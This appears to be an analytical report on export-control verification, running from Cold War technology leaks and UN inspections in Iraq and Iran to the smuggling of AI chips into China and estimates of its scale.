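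King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) records that at least two of the machines were running in a Leningrad shipyard by December 1983. Four smaller ones followed, disguised as drilling machines. Nobody outside the deal seems to have noticed for another two years.

According to Japanese officials, the Moscow manager of Wako Koeki, a small trading company that had arranged the sale, revealed it. In December 1985 he threatened to expose the sale unless someone paid him, and when nobody did, he wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they had instead pieced the story together from a series of clues. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA analyst, dates the first American intelligence on the machines to early or mid-1986. That timing fits the Japanese account, although both accounts could be partly true.

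Even then, Japan denied the sale several times, once relying on information from Toshiba. It admitted breaking CoCom rules only in mid-1987, after the American press had reported the story and more than three years after the first machines had started operating. The analyst recalls that officials in both governments complained about the CIA's findings, and that one Defense Department official wanted the agency to report only what it could prove in court.

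Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm, but the machines stayed in Leningrad. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody really knew. Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had similar French equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that Norwegian investigators did find that several Western companies had been involved in such sales over a long period.

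### Why Soviet computing stayed behind

The Soviet Union never caught up in computing, but estimates of how far behind it was differ widely. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated in 1985 that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years to 4–6 years over about a decade, largely because of imported equipment. Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's former science adviser, later put the lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years. The estimates may differ partly because they measured different things, since a factory that can make a few good copies of a Western chip may still be years away from making millions that work.

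If the American estimate was right, smuggled equipment made a large difference, and stricter controls would have been very useful. Sagdeev's account instead suggests that the Soviet Union fell just as far behind despite obtaining thousands of machines, and that the main problem was its own industry.

There is good evidence that controls had some effect. Collectors failed to meet about two-thirds of their requests each year, and the KGB never obtained the design of a supercomputer. Buyers who had to use false names could not count on the maker for training or spare parts. This support mattered enough that the image-processing computer went back to California for repairs.

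Soviet industry also made poor use of the technology it had, which the controls do not explain. Weiss, who helped to design the American restrictions, says that Soviet managers struggled to turn laboratory results into products and that quality control was poor. The white paper listed weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy and excessive secrecy as causes. A study that Wrubel cites found that Soviet industry failed to combine imported technology effectively with its own. The weakness was more serious in some fields than in others, since the Soviet Union matched or slightly surpassed the West in several technologies for tanks and artillery. Poor quality control does more harm in chipmaking, because a tiny manufacturing flaw can ruin a chip.

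Relying on foreign technology was not in itself a mistake. Hanson points out in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin* that other late-developing countries also got part of their growth from techniques already in use elsewhere. But Soviet engineers could copy a chip only after someone in the West had made it, and by the time they were producing it, Western companies were usually selling something better. Copying also became harder as chips grew more complex. An engineer might have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and then work out the manufacturing steps, which were much harder to discover from the finished chip than the connections were.

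## Iraq and Iran: inspectors and United Nations control of imports

The Soviet Union never had to let foreign inspectors into its computer factories. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors who were already visiting its nuclear sites before the Gulf War of 1991. After Iraq lost the war, the United Nations set up a far more intrusive system, which eventually required both Iraq and its suppliers to report sensitive sales. Iran later agreed to route its nuclear purchases through the UN in return for sanctions relief.

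### What inspectors missed before 1991

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Iraq, like other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, gave the agency a list of its nuclear material and the sites that held it. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year and found that the reactor fuel matched the records. Iraqi scientists were using other buildings at Tuwaitha, and sites missing from the list, to try to enrich uranium for a bomb.

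Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency could in theory ask to see an undeclared site, but it had never done so. It learned the scale of Iraq's nuclear programme only after the war, when Iraq had to open everything to inspection. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying huge uranium-separation magnets away from a military base, while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads.

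*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) notes that the discovery exposed gaps in the system's coverage of undeclared sites and foreign procurement. The Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement that the IAEA adopted in 1997, addresses both. States are free to refuse it, but a state that accepts must declare more of its nuclear industry, including workshops that make centrifuge parts but hold no uranium, and must report exports of specialised nuclear equipment. Inspectors can also visit other locations, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium.

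Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures where the protocol applied, whereas the older system repeatedly missed secret facilities. This is encouraging, but neither record would include facilities that were never found. States with nothing to hide may also be more willing to sign the protocol. The agency still depends on tips from national intelligence services to learn where to look.

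### Iraq's suppliers

Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes relied heavily on imports. *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a history by UNMOVIC, the UN body that took over inspections in Iraq in 1999, reports that more than 200 foreign suppliers provided critical technology and materials between the mid-1970s and 1990. Payments went through about 80 branches of foreign banks. Some suppliers knew what Iraq wanted the goods for, but many did not.

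At first Iraq bought through ordinary contracts, because no international controls covered most of what it was buying. After UN investigators found in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq war, supplier governments began to require licences for exports of the relevant chemicals, and later of equipment and missile technology. Iraq ran short of ingredients for chemical weapons and failed to buy the large fermenters it wanted for its biological programme.

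Iraq then began placing orders through the state oil-refining organisation and the ministries of agriculture and health, which had plausible civilian reasons to buy chemicals and laboratory equipment. It switched to suppliers in countries with weaker export controls, stocked up in case those countries tightened their controls too, and tried to buy foreign companies for their technology. Brokers in third countries supplied false end-user certificates, and Iraq used one of them to import several hundred tonnes of a key chemical.

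Buying through long chains of brokers cost Iraq more money and left more paperwork. After the war, inspectors collected contracts, bank records and shipping documents, and questioned everyone from senior managers to truck drivers. They traced the packaging of some bacterial growth medium to its supplier, which told them how much it had sold to Iraq. The inspectors used that figure to press Iraq until it disclosed parts of its biological weapons programme in 1995. Iraqi officials did not know how much the suppliers had already revealed, so they sometimes named companies the inspectors had never heard of.

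### Declarations, cameras and tags

In April 1991 Security Council Resolution 687 ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. A near-total trade embargo stayed in force. The IAEA oversaw nuclear disarmament, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), oversaw the rest. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere at any time, as Allied officers had in Germany after 1918.

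Iraq had to declare everything it had made, bought, used or destroyed, and the inspectors checked whether the totals balanced. In one example from UNSCOM's *Tenth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995), Iraq said it had produced about 80 major subsystems for Scud-type missile engines, rejected 53 as unfit, used up 17 in tests and destroyed the other 10. The sum was correct, but UNSCOM had no evidence to support Iraq's account of how many it had made or what had happened to them.

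Iraq had created much of this difficulty itself. By its own account, it secretly destroyed most of its missile stock in the summer of 1991, with no inspectors present. If that was true, it also destroyed the best proof that the banned missiles were gone. UNSCOM never fully solved the problem. UNSCOM (1999) acknowledged that its final accounts of Iraq's weapons rested in many instances on totals that Iraq had declared.

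Inspectors also had to stop Iraq from using its permitted factories to make new weapons. Monitoring of Iraq's missile work began in August 1994. UNSCOM (1996) reported that by April 1996 more than 40 cameras were running at 16 missile sites, and resident teams had made over 150 visits in about four months. Inspectors tagged the short-range missiles that Iraq could keep and checked them three times in 1995 for signs of modification. Helicopters and an American U-2 spy plane took aerial photographs.

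The United Nations (1994) recognised when it planned the system that none of these methods was enough alone. A camera could show that a machine had left a known factory, but not that a similar machine was running somewhere else. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes video inspections of data centres but warns that the footage could be staged or synthetic.

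Delays made inspection results harder to interpret. In March 1996 Iraq kept a team of 44 inspectors waiting outside five sites for anywhere from 2 to more than 17 hours. The inspectors found nothing banned. UNSCOM said it would normally have taken this as good evidence that there was nothing there, but the delays had reduced its confidence.

Iraq made its largest disclosures after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan in August 1995 following a family quarrel. Iraq then invited the inspectors to collect information that, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1995), Kamel had supposedly ordered officials to withhold. UNSCOM received a large collection of documents from a farm near Baghdad, and Iraq raised its declared production of the nerve agent VX from 260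 kilograms to 3.3 tonnes. Four years of inspections had already given UNSCOM good reason to suspect that Iraq was hiding something. In some areas Iraq's admissions confirmed what UNSCOM's analysts believed, though they had not been able to establish the quantities themselves.

The work was cheap by military standards. UNSCOM spent $20–25 million a year in cash, and governments supplied aircraft, staff and equipment worth about twice as much. But UNSCOM had no regular UN budget, and by October 1996 it expected to run out of money at the end of the year.

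### Making buyer and seller report the same sale

The embargo let some goods through, including vaccines and other items that could help a weapons programme. UN officials also expected imports to grow once the Council relaxed the sanctions. On 27 March 1996 the Council therefore adopted Resolution 1051, which made both sides of a sale report it. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996) sets out the procedure:

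1. A company planning to sell Iraq an item on the UN's list told its own government, which notified a joint UNSCOM and IAEA office in New York before the goods left.
2. Iraq sent a separate notice to the inspectors' centre in Baghdad, also before shipment.
3. Both notices named the supplier, the item, the end user and the expected shipping date.
4. Staff compared the notices with each other and with earlier declarations, and inspectors could then visit the site to look for the goods.

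While the embargo lasted, a separate sanctions committee still decided whether a sale could go ahead. The mechanism did not license sales, but it could reveal when only one side had reported one. If a German company reported a pump that Iraq had not mentioned, inspectors knew what to ask for and where it was supposed to be. If Iraq reported a pump and the seller's government did not, that government had a gap in its controls. If neither side reported the pump, the office in New York had no reports to compare.

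Iraq had to start reporting by 26 May 1996, and other countries followed on 1 October, almost five years after the Council had first asked for such a mechanism. Only one government said it was not ready. UNSCOM (1996) reported that the early Iraqi notices mostly concerned chemicals. It also complained that it had no office space for the extra experts it needed to process the forms. Russia voted for the resolution but insisted that it set no precedent, while Egypt worried that it had no time limit.

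UNMOVIC (2006) later concluded that the mechanism had provided a high degree of confidence that Iraq was not diverting dual-use goods to banned programmes. However, UNMOVIC was assessing its own system, and its conclusion could apply only to goods that somebody had reported. Inspectors also left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for nearly four years, during which nobody could check whether imported machines were at their declared locations.

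### The gyroscopes in the Tigris

One smuggling operation, which ended a few months before the Council adopted the mechanism, involved goods that neither side would have reported. *The Mystery of the Sunken Gyros* (Orlov and Potter, 1998) reconstructs the operation from interviews with Russian, Iraqi, UN and Western sources, many of them unnamed.

Wi'am Gharbiya, a Palestinian-Jordanian businessman, arrived in Moscow in September 1993 to look for missile guidance parts for Iraq. An Iraqi postgraduate student translated for him, and contacts at the student's university led him to an institute outside the city that took apart old submarine missiles. He bought samples and got them through customs with a bribe. In August 1994, the month UNSCOM's missile monitoring began, an Iraqi missile centre secretly agreed to pay him $3.9 million for guidance instruments and other parts.

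In 1995 Gharbiya ordered about 80 sets of guidance instruments from the institute. They came from missiles built to carry nuclear warheads more than 4,000 miles. He promised the Russian suppliers $120,000, or about $150 for each of some 800 parts, payable once his Iraqi customer had accepted the goods. The institute transferred the instruments to a front company in the same town. Another firm, managed by Nigerians, handled the customs papers and described the instruments as "micromotors". The instruments went to Jordan on scheduled flights, and some had reached Baghdad by late July.

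Hussein Kamel defected on 8 August. A week later the director of the missile centre ordered his staff to dump guidance instruments in the Tigris. On 10 November Jordan seized the parts still in its territory. It acted on a tip from US intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Parts Bound for Iraq Are Seized*, although other accounts credit Israel. Iraq publicly denied having bought any such parts. In December Iraqi divers, working under UNSCOM's direction, pulled more than 200 instruments and components out of the river, many with Russian serial numbers.

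| | Gyroscopes | Accelerometers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived in Jordan | 240 | 240 |
| Seized there | 120 | 120 |
| Recovered from the river | 33 | 26 |
| Missing | 87 | 94 |

Each missile needed three of each, so the missing instruments would have been enough for about 30 missiles. Orlov and Potter could not find out whether they were still lying in the mud. They also could not trace the manufacturing equipment that Gharbiya appears to have bought.

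UNSCOM's cameras had been watching Iraqi missile factories for about a year when the parts arrived, but nobody had installed the parts in anything the cameras could see. The reporting mechanism would probably have missed them too, because the sellers lied to Russian customs and Iraq concealed the purchase from UNSCOM. The serial numbers helped only after someone had found the parts, by making it difficult for Russia to keep denying where they came from. Russian prosecutors still closed the case in February 1998 without charging anyone, arguing that the parts had been sold as scrap metal. Breaking the embargo had also not been a crime in Russia until November 1997.

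### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the 2003 invasion, the United States and its allies sent a team of more than a thousand people, the Iraq Survey Group, to search for banned weapons. Its members could enter any building, read captured files and question imprisoned officials. In its final report of September 2004, the group said it had found no stockpiles. Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and made no organised effort to restart it. But it had developed missiles that flew further than 150 kilometres, and the group believed that Saddam Hussein wanted to resume weapons work once sanctions ended.

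Iraq had meanwhile rebuilt its purchasing network. In 1991 its Military Industrialization Commission, which ran the arms factories, set up many front companies, the most important being Al-Basha'ir. These companies smuggled oil, moved money and imported weapons and dual-use goods, often with help from the Iraqi intelligence service. The Iraq Survey Group found that after about 1998 Iraq relied less on Arab and former Soviet states for supplies and more on some of the leading powers, including members of the Security Council. Captured papers recorded contracts with Russian companies, although the Russian government denied supplying weapons. Yemen also became a transit point.

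Some of Iraq's illicit income came from the UN's oil-for-food programme. From late 1996 Iraq could sell oil and spend the proceeds, held in a UN-controlled account, on food, medicine and other approved goods. Iraq charged oil buyers secret fees and had suppliers inflate their prices by about 10 per cent, then pay the extra back to Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group estimated Iraq's illicit income between 1991 and 2003 at about $11 billion. Less than a fifth came from these two schemes. Most came from trade agreements with neighbours such as Syria, Turkey and Jordan, and the UN Security Council had tolerated the Jordanian trade for years.

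Iraq was buying mostly conventional arms and industrial equipment, though an outsider who had seen only the money and the front companies might reasonably have concluded that it was rebuilding its banned weapons. Apart from the missile parts, UNMOVIC found no evidence that the goods Iraq tried to buy between 1991 and 1995 were for banned programmes.

### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 Western intelligence discovered that Iraq was trying to buy up to 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy, and Jordanian authorities intercepted a shipment. They were right to do so, because tubes of that strength and width can serve as the spinning part of a centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium, and UN rules barred Iraq from importing them.

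CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. They pointed to the alloy, the very precise dimensions and Iraq's efforts to keep the purchase secret. Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy disagreed. The tubes were 81 millimetres wide, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick, far too thick for any efficient centrifuge. Iraq had used tubes of the same size for years to make small artillery rockets, and IAEA inspectors had records of them.

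Iraq's secrecy was poor evidence of whether the tubes were for rockets or a nuclear program. Iraq could not legally import them for any purpose, so its rocket engineers had as much reason to hide the order as its nuclear scientists would have had. The precise dimensions did seem odd for a cheap rocket, but engineers may also ask for more exact parts to make rockets fly straighter.

In October 2002 a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies sided with the CIA on the tubes, though the Energy and State departments dissented. By then Condoleezza Rice, the president's national security adviser, had said on television that the tubes were really suited only to nuclear weapons programmes. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that his inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The invasion began 13 days later,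 and the Iraq Survey Group eventually reached the same conclusion as ElBaradei.

### Uncertainty as a cause of war

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro used the Iraq war to illustrate a wider theory in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They argue that if a state can see its rival starting to arm, it can deter the rival and avoid war by threatening to attack before the new weapons are ready. But if the rival can arm in secret, it may be tempted to try. The first state knows this and may attack without proof, even when the rival has done nothing.

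A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose a state would lose *L* if its rival armed successfully, and *C* if it fought a preventive war to stop the rival from arming. If *q* is the probability that the rival is arming, attacking makes sense when *qL* > *C*, or *q* > *C/L*. If *C* is a fifth of *L*, attacking makes sense when *q* is above 20 per cent.

The rival can work this out too. If the first state never attacked without proof, the rival would arm whenever it thought it could hide the work, but if the first state always attacked, the rival would gain nothing by arming and the attacks would be pointless. In the model, the rival therefore arms just often enough to keep the suspicion at 20 per cent, and the first state sometimes attacks without proof. Four out of five of those attacks hit a rival that was not arming. If the harm from war fell to a tenth of the loss, the share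 would rise to nine out of ten. In this theory, the more effective preventive war is, the larger the share of these attacks that hit states that are not arming.

On this view, better monitoring can prevent wars by discouraging secret arming and by reassuring the state that might otherwise attack. But the reassurance works only if that state believes what the inspectors report.

David Lake argued in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010) that rational bargaining theories explain the Iraq war poorly, because leaders on both sides ignored or misread available information. The case of Iraq's aluminum tubes supports his objection. The American government had its own centrifuge experts, and UN inspectors were back in Iraq from November 2002. If uncertainty had been the main cause of the war, their findings should have weakened the case for it.

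Debs and Monteiro's theory offers a partial answer, since inspectors could never prove that Iraq had no secret programme, and Iraq might have expelled them again once the American troops went home. The theory explains well why a fairly weak suspicion could be enough for a powerful state to attack, but not why the suspicion hardly fell as the evidence against it grew.

### Iran's approved route for nuclear purchases

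Iran had also used secret suppliers for its nuclear programme. In 2015 it agreed with six powers (Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States) to limit the programme in return for relief from sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and created the procurement channel, through which Iran could legally buy nuclear and dual-use goods. The channel opened in January 2016.

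The seller's government had to apply to the Security Council, describing the goods, naming the end user and attaching a statement of the goods' intended use signed by an Iranian authority. The Council passed the request to a working group of the six powers and Iran, which the European Union coordinated. The group had 20 working days to decide, with a possible extension of 10. One objection normally blocked a sale, although members could appeal to a higher committee. If the group recommended approval, the sale went ahead unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days.

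The IAEA could then inspect the most specialised nuclear items where Iran was using them, and the exporting country could check dual-use goods. The Iranian channel required permission for a sale, not just notice of it as Iraq's mechanism had.

Few governments used the UN procurement channel for Iran. They submitted only about 40 requests in the first three years, and roughly two-thirds succeeded. Exporters had to fill in unfamiliar forms and wait for weeks, and many banks would not handle payments from Iran even for legal goods. The problem became much worse in May 2018, when the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement and brought back its own sanctions. Companies with UN approval for a sale could then still face American penalties for making it.

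The low number of requests may mean that Iran needed little, or that it bought what it needed outside the approval process. The working group's files could not show which, because they contained only the sales that someone had asked it to approve.

On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of serious violations and began a 30-day process to restore the older UN sanctions. The sanctions returned at the end of September, which closed the channel. Russia and China said the move had no legal force. The resolution was in any case due to expire on 18 October.

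### Iran after the strikes of 2025

By then inspectors knew far less about Iran's nuclear programme than they had in 2016. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and cut off the extra monitoring it had accepted under the deal. In 2022 it removed the IAEA's cameras from the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The agency could still measure uranium at declared enrichment plants, but it no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making or where they all were.

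Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them, Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors left in early July. They later returned, and by November they had carried out about a dozen inspections, but only at sites that the attacks had not damaged.

The IAEA estimated in November 2025 that Iran had possessed 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on the day the attacks began. That would be enough for about ten bombs, by the agency's usual yardstick, if Iran enriched it further. The agency had been unable to verify the stock since then, and said that it had lost continuity of knowledge, meaning that its chain of measurements and seals had broken. Satellite images could show craters and vehicles at the sites, but not whether the uranium was still underground or had been driven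 away. Even if inspectors returned and weighed every container Iran showed them, they would still have to work out whether any missing uranium had been destroyed, buried or hidden. They would also have no reliable count of the centrifuges Iran had built since 2021.

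## China since 2022: chips bought through intermediaries

China has never agreed to declare its AI chips, so nobody has the right to inspect them as UN teams inspected Iraqi factories. Outsiders have pieced the trade together from criminal cases, customs records, Chinese tenders and interviews with dealers. Some of this evidence is easy to find because Chinese law lets people sell chips that the United States has restricted, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power. The smugglers mostly break American law, in the United States or in the countries the chips pass through.

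In late 2023, just after the United States tightened its export controls, CNAS thought the trade was fairly small but expected it to grow. In April 2025 the United States also restricted the H20. Chinese customers had by then bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100s, and needed a substitute. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China over the next three months.

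### Super Micro and the dummy servers

On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men who had worked with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds AI servers. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* does not name the company, but *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirmed the connection the same day and said the company was not a defendant. Wally Liaw had co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, Steven Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

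Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men allegedly told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro sent the servers to its buildings in Taiwan and then on to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. To get the orders past Super Micro's compliance staff, the men and Company-1's executives allegedly wrote false records naming Company-1 as the final user.

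According to the charges, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that it had no room to store or use so many, and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that somewhere between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth went there, and estimates that the full order contained about 80,000 chips. Prosecutors put a figure only on the shipments to China between late April and mid-May 2025, which they say were worth at least $510 million. At the same price per chip, that would have paid for about 16,000 chips, enough for a large training cluster.

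Super Micro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025. According to the Department of Justice, the auditors examined some of the thousands of non-working dummy servers that the defendants had put in place of the real ones. Some of the dummies were used again for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Before the inspectors arrived, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies and their boxes. Warehouse surveillance cameras filmed them doing it.

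These inspectors had an advantage over the Allied officers in Germany, who never knew how many machine guns they were looking for, because Super Micro had a record of every server it had sold to Company-1. But a serial number on a sticker doesn't prove that the server underneath is the one that was sold, and inspectors can mistake a replica for a real server unless they try to run a program on it. This weakness is one reason for the interest in location verification, which tests the working chip itself.

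The checks also came late. The scheme began around October 2023 and the Commerce Department's inspection took place in December 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. By then most of the alleged shipments had already gone. BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the court unsealed the charges, so officials did suspect something before the public knew.

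In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts: conspiring to break export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has not pleaded guilty, and Chang has not yet appeared in court. Super Micro said in August that an independent review had found its current senior managers knew nothing of the alleged scheme.

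Sun's plea is strong evidence that at least some of the alleged conduct took place. It does not prove the case against Liaw, who is entitled to a trial, or establish how much of the $2.5 billion reached China.

### Megaspeed's unaccounted processors

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, runs data centres in Malaysia and rents computing power to Chinese customers. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia had catalogued servers at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The catalogue does not cover the other 50,000 or so, more than a third of the total.

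The gap is a good reason to investigate but is weaker evidence than the Super Micro indictment. Some processors could have been in storage, or on their way to a site, when Nvidia made its list. Customs data and a supplier's inventory may also cover different dates. Under Epoch AI's model, anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 could have gone to China. Megaspeed denies diverting any chips there, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

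Several governments have looked at Megaspeed. Singapore confirmed in November 2026 that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia said it was investigating whether the chips had left the country. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates security threats using public records, traced a network of owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China, which can suggest a motive but doesn't show where the servers are.

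The American response caused a public quarrel. WOKV's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the Commerce Department of acting too late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after press reports about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Those reports made the case widely known but did not establish what happened to the missing processors.

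If officials did delay for the sake of relations with China, they had a precedent in Britain and France, which withdrew their inspectors from Germany in 1927 partly because they wanted a settlement with it.

### Chips in tenders and customs records

Smaller deals sometimes appear in public records. C4ADS reviewed Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for about $1.7 million. The chips were often listed in a few lines of a much larger contract, and the sellers were often regional dealers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

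The examples in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* vary in strength as evidence. A research institute under China's industry ministry awarded a contract that included four A100s, which the United States has restricted since October 2022. Shanghai Maritime University had issued a tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet chosen a supplier. An entry for Peking University's health science centre lists restricted networking equipment but no Nvidia processor.

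A contract does not show when a chip entered China. A dealer might have imported an A100 legally before the export controls took effect and sold it three years later. C4ADS notes that most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese state and its defence industry, but an institute with defence contracts may use its chips for other work, and the purpose stated in a tender is hard to check from outside.

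C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted processors that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong or mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each. At the prices in the Super Micro case, $268,000 would buy roughly one server with eight chips.

Customs data can show a route and its repeated use, but not who finally installed the goods. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so it would miss any shipped under a false description, like the "micromotors" label that one firm used for missile gyroscopes bound for Iraq. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The comparison with Company-1 supports this, since all 50 shipments together cost about half of one per cent of what that company spent.

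### From known cases to a total

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought a total of about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all China's AI computing power, the low estimate about a fifth, and the high estimate more than half.

The estimate combines two models, one starting with diversion and the other with resale inside China. Since smuggled chips normally go through both stages, the two models should give similar answers. For each model, a computer repeatedly picks a random value for every uncertain input and calculates a total, then records how widely the totals vary.

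For the diversion model, Epoch AI listed the cases from 2024 and 2025 it found in indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The list adds up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The H100e figure is larger because many of the chips were B200s, each counted as about two and a half H100s. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, together almost nine-tenths of the total.

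The model then makes three adjustments:

- It allows for doubt about how many chips in each case reached China. For Super Micro it uses between half and all of the servers, and for Megaspeed between none and all of the missing processors.
- It assumes that about 80 per cent of what the sources allege is accurate, with a range of 61 to 94 per cent.
- It divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light. The middle value is about 25 per cent.

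The detection rate matters most, and nobody has measured it. Epoch AI drew on estimates that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and about 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals through their records. The Super Micro case fits this argument well. But tax authorities can estimate how much evasion they miss by auditing a random sample of people, and no one can do that with chip smugglers.

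Epoch AI also gives the range for this rate in two ways. The main text puts it at 10 to 80 per cent, while a note puts it at 10 to 60 per cent. A simplified calculation shows how much the choice matters. Using the middle of each range for Super Micro and Megaspeed, adding the smaller cases and applying the 80 per cent accuracy figure leaves about 150,000 H100e of detected smuggling. The total then depends on how much remains hidden:

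| Assumed detection rate | Implied total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | about 190,000 |

The same evidence therefore supports totals that differ by a factor of eight. The full model's middle estimate is about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Relying on two large cases causes another problem, because if the detection rate stays fixed, each large case that investigators uncover raises the estimate of hidden trade. At a 25 per cent detection rate, the simplified calculation gives about 270,000 without Super Micro and about 600,000 with it, although the indictment only revealed chips that had already gone. An analyst who learns of a case this large should probably conclude that the detection rate is higher than it seemed, and raise it.

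### Counting the sellers

Epoch AI's resale model begins with dealers in China, multiplying a likely number of sellers by a likely number of chips per seller. It follows the method of an earlier CNAS estimate. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors of restricted chips and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. It spoke to 11, and one said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time.

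For 2024 it assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each generally selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that about 82 per cent of chips go through the market, and added the rest, which buyers arrange to import without a dealer. For example, if 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips in a year, they would sell 120,000, and the total with direct imports would be about 146,000.

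Small changes in these guesses greatly change the estimate. The lowest figures for both inputs give fewer than 8,000 chips a year through dealers, and the highest give 1.8 million. Neither extreme is likely, but the spread between them is why the upper end of the resale estimate is so high. The range for the number of sellers is wider for 2025, at 20 to 200, because fewer reporters counted them. Epoch AI also allowed for some much larger sellers during the months when the H20 was restricted. The Financial Times had reported that one of them, the company Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips.

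The resale model gives about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged the two models, giving the diversion model more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The final estimate is 660,000, with a narrower range than either model's.

The narrower range is reasonable only if the two models' errors are independent, and they are not fully independent. Several brokers appear in both models, and some of the servers that the Financial Times saw for sale may be those that prosecutors say left Company-1. Epoch AI acknowledges the overlap. It also says the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, which is hard to reconcile with a diversion model whose likely range begins at 180,000.

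Two earlier estimates were lower. CNAS put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, within a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended that work to 2025. The table gives medians, and those for the two years add up to less than the median for both years together because each range extends much further above its median than below it.

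| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, CNAS and ChinaTalk | 136,000 | 216,000 | 378,000 |
| Chips, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 |
| H100e, CNAS and ChinaTalk | 103,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
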